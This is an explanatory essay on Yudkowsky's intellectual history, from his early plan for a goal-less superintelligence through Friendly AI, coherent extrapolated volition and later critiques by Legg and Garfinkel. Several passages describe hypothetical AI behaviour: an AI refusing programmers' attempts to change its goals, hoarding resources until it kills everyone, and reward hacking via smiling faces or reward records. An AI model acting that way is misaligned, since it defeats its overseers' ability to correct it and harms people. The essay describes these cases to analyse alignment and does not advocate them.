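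Yudkowsky raises a more practical difficulty in *Could Anything Be Right?* (2008). In 1999 he believed that he knew nothing about morality, but that a superintelligence would work it out. But someone has to write the first program, and a programmer who has no idea what morality is has no reason to think one program is more likely to find it than another. He quotes Marcello Herreshoff, who worked with him on AI, as saying that people never bother running a program unless they know something important about its output. Letting the AI write its own successor doesn't help, because the first version still needs some way of thinking about what morality is.

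His own solution is to start from the moral reactions people already have and leave them open to revision. One reader replied that evolution happened to produce these reactions, so they are as arbitrary as a stone tablet inscribed with "thou shalt murder". This is a serious objection to their authority, but it doesn't give the programmer another starting point.

### Three "hard problems"

Eliezer1997, as Yudkowsky calls his 1997 self, also had to answer the familiar objection that nobody can derive an "ought" from pure logic, because every "ought" rests on an earlier one. He observed that a similar argument would prove that nothing exists, since every cause seems to need an earlier cause. He therefore grouped morality with the existence of the universe and conscious experience as three "hard problems".

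Yudkowsky thought consciousness and morality were probably linked. He saw the felt quality of pleasure as one of the best candidates for something desirable in itself, so people might have to explain consciousness before they could explain morality. Philosophers had failed to solve either problem for 2,500 years, which he took as evidence that both were too hard for humans. Yet the problems seemed too simple to have complicated solutions, so he reasoned that the solutions had to lie outside the range of human concepts. He believed that explaining consciousness would require new physics and that only a superintelligence could understand it.

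The quantum theory from the 2007 post was therefore part of his case for building AI. He used one Mysterious Answer, about consciousness, to support another, about morality, and in both he treated his own confusion as a discovery about the world. "A superintelligence will find out" also has the main defect of élan vital, because it doesn't explain how anything would happen. Yudkowsky later wrote, "You cannot manipulate confusion," meaning that people can't make useful plans around something that still baffles them, or use one baffling thing to explain another.

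### Acting on a best guess

He concludes from this that people may think with vague ideas while they look for better ones, but must never rely on them. "You don't build a superintelligence based on an interim understanding," he writes, not even the best one available, because a good excuse for stepping on a blank spot on the map doesn't help if the spot hides a land mine.

As general advice, requiring a theory before building would rule out most of engineering. Masons built cathedrals without a theory of stress, and steam engines ran for more than a century before physicists worked out thermodynamics. The reply is that AI is a special case, because people could learn from a fallen tower and build a better one, whereas a superintelligence with the wrong goals might leave nobody to try again. This is a good answer if the first serious failure would be final and smaller trials would not reveal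 the fault beforehand. Yudkowsky never built such a machine, so his memoir can't establish either condition.

Waiting can also be risky. Eliezer1997 was in a hurry because he feared that nanotechnological weapons would come first, and Yudkowsky's response is that even a good reason for hurrying does not prevent failure. If a hurried attempt is certain to fail, Yudkowsky is right that hurrying gains nothing. If it has some chance of success, people have to weigh their best guess of that chance against their best guess of the danger of waiting.

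### What he wrote at the time

Yudkowsky warns that memory is fallible and that he doesn't trust his reconstruction of his old ideas. He asks readers not to make him reread his old writings, because "that's too much pain", but enough of them survive to check the main points of his account.

The central argument does appear in Yudkowsky's early writing. In November 1996 he announced an essay called *Staring into the Singularity*, with an "Interim Meaning of Life": "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" He had not yet noticed the danger of nanotechnology, which fits his memory that the plan came first and the new reason later. In his December message, he explained that he couldn't find the meaning of life, so his goal was to find it through the Singularity. He compared the meaning of life to the universe's first cause and to consciousness, but didn't mention new physics. In *Singularity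 Analysis* (1998) he wrote that the possibility of a meaningless life "cancels out", and named the experience of pleasure as the most plausible objective good.

The argument was also part of an AI design. Yudkowsky announced *Coding a Transhuman AI*, then about half finished, in September 1998, and summarised its logic for the philosopher Nick Bostrom the following February. The AI begins with no goals. It considers two statements with unknown probabilities, that at least one goal has nonzero value and that all goals have zero value. If all goals have zero value, no choice is better than any other, so the AI acts as if some valuable goal exists and can start by trying to find out what it is.

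Bostrom had suggested giving such machines respect for human rights as a fundamental value, since they would revise it anyway if they discovered an objective morality. This deals neatly with the case that the wager ignores. Yudkowsky said he could accept the suggestion, but he worried that goals imposed at the start would conflict with goals the AI worked out for itself. By September 2000, he had come to support giving an AI default goals in case life has no meaning.

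Another correspondent, Dan Fabulich, found the same gap in March 1999. He objected that "some goals have value" and "all goals have zero value" were not the only possibilities, because a goal can have value to one agent and not to anyone else. Yudkowsky replied the same day that the published section was out of date and that he had "decoupled" the AI's goal system from objective morality. He was already repairing the argument, but he had not given up the project it supported.

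Yudkowsky's memory is less reliable about definitions. In 2008 he writes that Eliezer1996 would have been loath to define intelligence at all, but in December 1996 he said he had "a technical definition of 'smartness'". It measured smartness by what a mind sees as obvious, sees as obvious in retrospect, can invent and can comprehend. This isn't mathematics, so he may be right that he refused a mathematical definition. In January 1999 he also suggested defining objective morality as "the set of choices made by an SI", meaning a superintelligence. If there were only one superintelligence, it would then be moral by definition, whatever it did.

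"Supermorality" also makes him sound more optimistic than he was by then. In 1996 he wrote that superintelligences would be ethical and would not kill people. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (1998), he was still sure they would be ethical, but no longer sure that this would stop them from taking humans apart for spare atoms. He said that he was willing to accept the death of the entire human race, and that his "best-guess dedication" to the Singularity hardly changed whether the probabilities were 0% or 90%. *Could Anything Be Right?* describes this grimmer view, but dates it to 1999.

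The 2008 accounts of his folly leave out some precautions. In February 1999, Yudkowsky described an AI with rules such as "You are fallible" and "Don't harm humans", and said that a properly built one would ask for advice before changing its goals. But he wanted the AI to hold these rules as conclusions, with stated reasons and some probability, rather than as fixed commands. A mistake in its reasoning about morality could therefore also undermine the rule against harming humans.

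## How did he get from there to Friendly AI, and what has been made of the story?

Yudkowsky abandoned his plan in small steps over two or three years, and at first he thought he was improving it. In 2000 he still believed he had proved that building a superintelligence was right if anything was right. He took this to mean that nobody had good grounds to fight over the Singularity, and he found the idea of such a fight unbearably stupid. Then, as he recalls in *That Tiny Note of Discord*, he wondered whether some people might want an AI not to kill them even if life is meaningless.

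His easy answer was that if life is meaningless, nothing is right, including respecting those people's wishes. But those people have a reason to oppose his project now and support one that would respect their wishes. Their opposition could get in the way even if life does have a meaning, so the objection mattered on his own terms. He also thought of Brian Atkins, who was funding the Singularity Institute and would presumably rather not die. Yudkowsky felt that someone who helps out of altruism should not come to regret it.

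He took this for a small flaw in a nearly perfect theory and began to design a fallback morality to handle it. For the first time he had to work out in technical terms how to put a morality into a machine, instead of relying on the machine to discover one. In 2008 he wrote that his reasons for starting don't matter, because he learned from doing the work. That seems fair, but he was less alone in the thought than he makes it sound, since Bostrom and Fabulich had both raised the same difficulty with him early in 1999.

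### Friendly AI as a precaution

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) set out his design at nearly book length. A Friendly AI was to benefit people and not harm them, however far it advanced beyond human ability. He advised designers to assume the worst, as an engineer builds a bridge for ten times the expected traffic. They were to plan for the possibility that the AI would become superintelligent within hours and that its programmers would make fundamental philosophical errors.

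Most of the design deals with those errors. Suppose an AI has three goals and its programmers want to remove the third. An AI that is certain of its goals predicts that it will achieve all three if it refuses the change and only two if it accepts, so it refuses. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to hold its goals as uncertain hypotheses about what they should be and to treat what the programmers tell it as evidence, so that it would have a reason to welcome corrections.

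In one of his examples, a programmer tells an AI to love its mommy and daddy, and the AI concludes that it should turn the universe into copies of the programmer. An AI that knows it has misunderstood goals before will check first. Suppose, for illustration, that it is 95% sure of its plan, that asking loses 1 unit of value and that a mistake loses 1,000. Going ahead without asking has an expected loss of 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 units, compared with 1 for asking, so it asks.

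Yudkowsky recognised that uncertainty alone is not enough. An AI might decide that its real goal is to satisfy the programmer, and then rewire the programmer's brain for maximum satisfaction. So he wanted the AI to regard its entire design, including its way of learning goals, as the work of fallible people who may have meant something else. This is difficult because the AI needs a fairly good idea of what people mean before it can recognise their mistakes. He called his conclusion "still very tentative".

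In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, he criticises himself for treating all this as a contingency plan. The plan let him admit a 10% chance, and later 20%, that he had been wrong, without feeling that everything was lost. But nothing forced him to rethink his strategy. He dropped a 1999 idea for an open-source crash programme to build AI, but still meant to start coding as soon as the Singularity Institute had the money.

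The 2001 text shows that he had changed his philosophy more than this suggests. He wrote that he had relied entirely on the possibility of an objective morality for at least a year or two, but now considered it only one possibility. He had realised that even an objective morality might require some starting content from the programmers. So he gave up the main premise of his old argument for hurrying well before he stopped hurrying.

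### Optimization processes

In 2002 Yudkowsky published online a draft chapter about the structure of human intelligence. Emil Gilliam, a reader and donor, pointed out that his proposed AI looked much like his picture of the human mind. Yudkowsky replied that a completely alien mind would probably be too hard for people to design, because they wouldn't understand what they were building. He later considered this a poor excuse, since people who don't understand flight likewise suppose that a flying machine needs feathers.

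By his own account, an unfinished science-fiction story changed his mind. In the story, a physical effect that works across time makes a certain event happen. The event's causes must then happen too, and so must their causes. The result looks planned, although nothing is thinking. He already knew of two other things that produce unlikely results, human intelligence and natural selection, and with a third example he saw what they had in common. Each steers the future into a small set of the possible outcomes, which is what he means by an optimization process.

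The word "goal" had misled him, because it suggests a person who wants something and who can also ask whether it is worth wanting. The effect in his story asks nothing of the kind. A simple optimizer can be written as a rule: choose the action a that gives the largest value of

Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes o, P(o | a) is the probability of an outcome if the optimizer takes that action, and U(o) is the value it assigns to the outcome. Greater intelligence means better estimates of P and a better search for actions. Neither changes U. An AI of this kind could understand perfectly what people consider right and still value only paperclips.

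He could now see that his 1997 design, so far as it was coherent enough to do anything, would have turned everything it could reach into generic tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stores of energy with no use. He doesn't spell out the steps, but they are easy to guess. The AI starts without goals and looks for one worth having. Computers and energy help with almost any goal, so it collects them in the meantime. If there is no objective goal to find, it never stops collecting, and it kills everyone in the process without achieving anything.

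Yudkowsky had discussed a similar scenario in 2001, a sceptic's example of an AI that is asked to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, and converts the solar system into computing hardware. At the time he thought such stories mostly came from imagining AI as too much like a person. After 2002 he thought his own design would behave like the AI in the example.

Readers of the 2008 series pointed out some of the insight's limits. One objected that many minds don't maximise anything, and Yudkowsky agreed that humans don't. Another expected the first powerful AIs to be a mass of improvised parts, prone to error. The formula shows that intelligence is compatible with almost any values, which is enough to defeat the argument of 1997, but it can't be used to predict which values a particular method of building AI will produce. For that prediction, he needs the further claim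 that designs safe for people are a tiny fraction of the possible ones and that builders won't find one by luck.

### "I'm not ready"

Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, dates his decision to stop to late 2002. He had to admit that he didn't know how to build a safe AI and wasn't ready to start. He didn't let himself say that he had almost destroyed the world, which would have flattered him. He also didn't let himself say that he had never come close because he had no code to run, since he had intended to write the code.

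*The Magnitude of His Own Folly* explains that he found this hard partly because researchers who wanted to build human-level AI respected people who had code or were only waiting for funds. He also blames his unexamined belief that the future could not really go wrong if people survived until the Singularity. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher with a project of his own, commented that trying to understand AI before building it already had a common name, "theoretical AI research", and that a good share of academics did it.

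Yudkowsky had stopped coding, but he still wanted to build an AI. A reader found a message from 9 December 2002 saying he would like to see research on enhancing human intelligence and offering his own ideas to anyone who would spend at least a hundred million dollars a year on it. He wrote that nobody took enough notice to fund such research and that computers kept getting faster, which was why he continued to work on AI.

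In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) restated the goal of Friendly AI and joked that "Friendly Really Powerful Optimization Process" would be a more accurate name. In his starting example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Handing him box A follows his decision but does not help him. Fred's "volition" is what he would choose if he knew where the diamond was. Yudkowsky proposed that an AI should work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, and act on those wishes where they agree.

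Agreement here depends on how strong and clear people's preferences are as well as how many people share them, so a strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused preference of 60%. He also wanted the AI to require less agreement to prevent something than to make it happen, and to shut down safely or call a programmer if people's wishes proved too chaotic to predict.

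This looks a little like the 1997 plan, since a superintelligence again works out the answer. But Yudkowsky now specifies that it should study people, and the diamond example gives at least one case where anyone can check the result. The fact Fred is missing in that example is simple, though. For harder questions, Yudkowsky writes that the AI takes what it knows of Fred's brain and does "something complicated", which openly leaves much of the method unexplained.

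He thought the hardest part was getting a machine to pursue the goal its designers intended, not choosing that goal. An AI trained to make humans smile may fill the solar system with tiny smiling faces, and one that learns from a reward button may devote everything to making larger and larger records of reward. Until someone could prevent such failures, he thought, arguments about which goal to choose were easy, fun and distracting.

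### Did Bayes lead him out?

Yudkowsky's own account in *My Bayesian Enlightenment*, also reprinted on Read the Sequences, is less tidy than the sequence a reader might infer from the 2007 post, in which he learned Bayesian reasoning and then saw his mistake. He had used Bayes' rule before he knew that "Bayesian" was the name of a school. Someone had asked him for the chance that a mathematician's two children are both boys, given that the mathematician says at least one is a boy.

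The usual answer is 1/3, because three equally likely families include a boy and one of them has two. Yudkowsky pointed out that a mother of a boy and a girl could just as well have mentioned the girl. Two boys have a prior probability of 1/4, and she is then certain to mention a boy. A boy and a girl have a prior probability of 1/2, and she then mentions the boy half the time. The two cases are equally likely after she speaks, so the answer is 1/2. (If someone had asked her whether she had at least one boy and she had said yes, 1/3 would be right.)

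At that stage he thought of Bayes' rule as a handy tool. *Creating Friendly AI* already contains much Bayesian language, and he wrote it while he was still eager to start coding. He then encountered research on human error through *Judgment Under Uncertainty*, the standard collection on the subject. Gilliam bought him the book out of annoyance that he read only what was online. A comment on *My Bayesian Enlightenment*, evidently by Gilliam, dates that annoyance to 2002 or 2003.

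The decisive book was *Probability Theory: The Logic of Science*, by the physicist E. T. Jaynes, which presents probability as a set of laws that nobody can break without contradiction. Yudkowsky isn't sure whether he read it before or after the realisation of 2002. He says it gave him the standard of accepting a design only when he understood why it had to be that way. In the same post, he says he came to a "full stop" after this lesson, while in "The Magnitude of His Own Folly" he stops because he has seen what his old design would do.

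On this evidence, Bayes probably did not lead him out of his early errors. His doubt in 2000 came from thinking about other people's interests, and his insight in 2002 came from comparing three examples, one of them fictional. He doesn't mention calculating a probability in either case. A habit of honesty and a perfectionist's refusal to leave a small objection alone helped him in 2000, and both belong at least as much to Traditional Rationality as to Bayes. Jaynes seems to have mattered more for what Yudkowsky did next. Years later, in Scientific American's interview *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, he said the main inspiration of Bayes was that there are rules at all.

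Some readers doubted the new standard. One called the first two chapters of Jaynes "wretchedly awful" and full of technical mistakes. Another asked for ten or twenty examples of scientists who had succeeded by doing only what they could not do in any other way, and suspected that few important discoveries outside mathematics came about that way.

### Legg's objection

The most practical criticism in 2008 came from Shane Legg, an AI researcher who co-founded DeepMind two years later. He understood Yudkowsky's plan as solving Friendliness before building a powerful AI. He thought people working without a concrete design would probably miss important things. He also expected solving Friendliness to take longer than building the first powerful AI, so a group that insisted on this order would probably not be the first to build one.

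Yudkowsky replied that working on Friendliness, which is not a separate module to add to an AI, already means working on AI with most possible designs ruled out as unsafe. As for the race, he wrote that "you're not being graded on a curve" and compared the problem to a blank wall, which is no easier to climb because somebody else is climbing too.

Legg answered that this didn't change his point. A small group that attempts a harder problem with fewer permitted methods is unlikely to finish first, and if it doesn't, its work is unlikely to affect the future. Most AI researchers he talked to thought worrying about safety was nuts. He would rather have a machine that will "only probably kill us" than one that almost certainly will, so he wanted to make the first powerful AI as safe as possible.

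A rough calculation helps to show where they disagree. Let w be a careful group's chance of finishing first, s the chance that its AI is safe, and c the chance that a rival's is. The chance of a good outcome is

w × s + (1 − w) × c

All the numbers here are invented, with c fixed at 1%.

| The careful group's choice | w | s | Chance of a good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now, partial safety possible | 50% | 10% | 5.5% |
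| Research first, small delay | 10% | 60% | 6.9% |
| Research first, long delay | 5% | 60% | about 4% |
| Build now, partial safety worthless | 50% | 0% | 0.5% |

Legg assumed that unfinished safety work is worth something, so that past some point more research does more harm than good. If it is worth nothing, as Yudkowsky's wall implies, hurrying is pointless. Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, sided with Yudkowsky but allowed that a plan with a known 1% chance of success would be worth using if disaster were otherwise 99.9% certain. This concedes a good deal to Legg, and their main remaining disagreement is about whether anyone could know that a half-finished design has even that chance. Kingreaper, a later reader, suggested that one group's safety work might be combined with another group's AI, a possibility the formula also leaves out.

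Legg was right about the order of events. Companies have since built powerful general-purpose AI without first solving Friendliness in Yudkowsky's sense. That doesn't settle whether partial safety work will be enough.

### A track record

In 2022 Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, used Yudkowsky's history to argue against giving his estimates of AI risk unusual weight. Garfinkel accepted that Yudkowsky had developed many of the early arguments and had perhaps thought about the subject longer than anyone. But he kept finding old papers and mailing-list posts with dramatic predictions that had turned out wrong or looked overconfident. The clearest example was the young Yudkowsky's belief that nanotechnology would probably kill everyone within about a decade. Garfinkel also thought Yudkowsky had been too sure that AI would improve very suddenly, and had relied too heavily on arguments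 that a capable agent will tend to behave as if it maximises a utility function ("coherence arguments").

One reply was that the nanotechnology prediction deserves no more attention than a silly high-school essay. Garfinkel disagreed, because few teenagers or people in their early twenties conclude that a technology is about to kill everyone and then spend years working to prevent it. He also thought the prediction was strikingly similar to the one Yudkowsky makes today.

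A stronger reply was that people who open up a new subject always have mixed records, and that people with clean records have mostly avoided large claims. On this view, Yudkowsky's general direction deserves more trust than almost anyone's, even if he tends to be overconfident. Garfinkel answered that having original ideas and giving accurate probabilities are different abilities. Someone choosing a career or funding research needs to know whether the risk is nearer 5% or 99%, and originality doesn't help much in estimating that.

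Garfinkel later conceded that he had picked his examples because they came to mind and supported his impression, and that he had not really shown how to weigh them against Yudkowsky's achievements. He was also willing to drop the example about coherence arguments. These concessions are substantial because nobody can estimate how often a person is wrong from a list of selected errors. They don't undermine the nanotechnology example, but it is only one case.

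Yudkowsky had faced a similar question in 2008, when a reader called Cormac asked how far his past failures had lowered his confidence in his current thinking. He answered that anyone can write confidently or doubtfully, and that people should look at what he did. He said his failures had raised the standard an AI idea had to meet before he relied on it, and had kept him from writing code. This is a good answer to the charge that he learned nothing, but it is less useful to Garfinkel, who wants to know how much to trust a number.

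### After 2025

For years after 2002, Yudkowsky still thought self-improving AI was the best way to secure humanity's future, provided somebody first learned how to make it safe. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which he wrote with Nate Soares of MIRI, argues instead that nobody should build a superintelligence with anything like present methods. This extends to everyone the rule he had set himself in 2002, not to proceed until he knew it was safe. The extended rule is much harder to apply, because he could decide to stop his own project, but stopping everyone requires governments and companies to agree.

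People still argue about his old ambition on LessWrong, including in a discussion called "Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI". They also still link to his 2008 confession, *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. GreaterWrong's copy lists links from MIRI's strategy update of January 2024 and from "Serious Flaws in CAST", a November 2025 post about a proposal to build AI whose only goal is to remain open to human correction. Yudkowsky also wanted the AI he envisioned in 2001 to accept correction, but because it was unsure of its goals. He rejected making acceptance of correction a goal in itself, which he thought was prone to failure.
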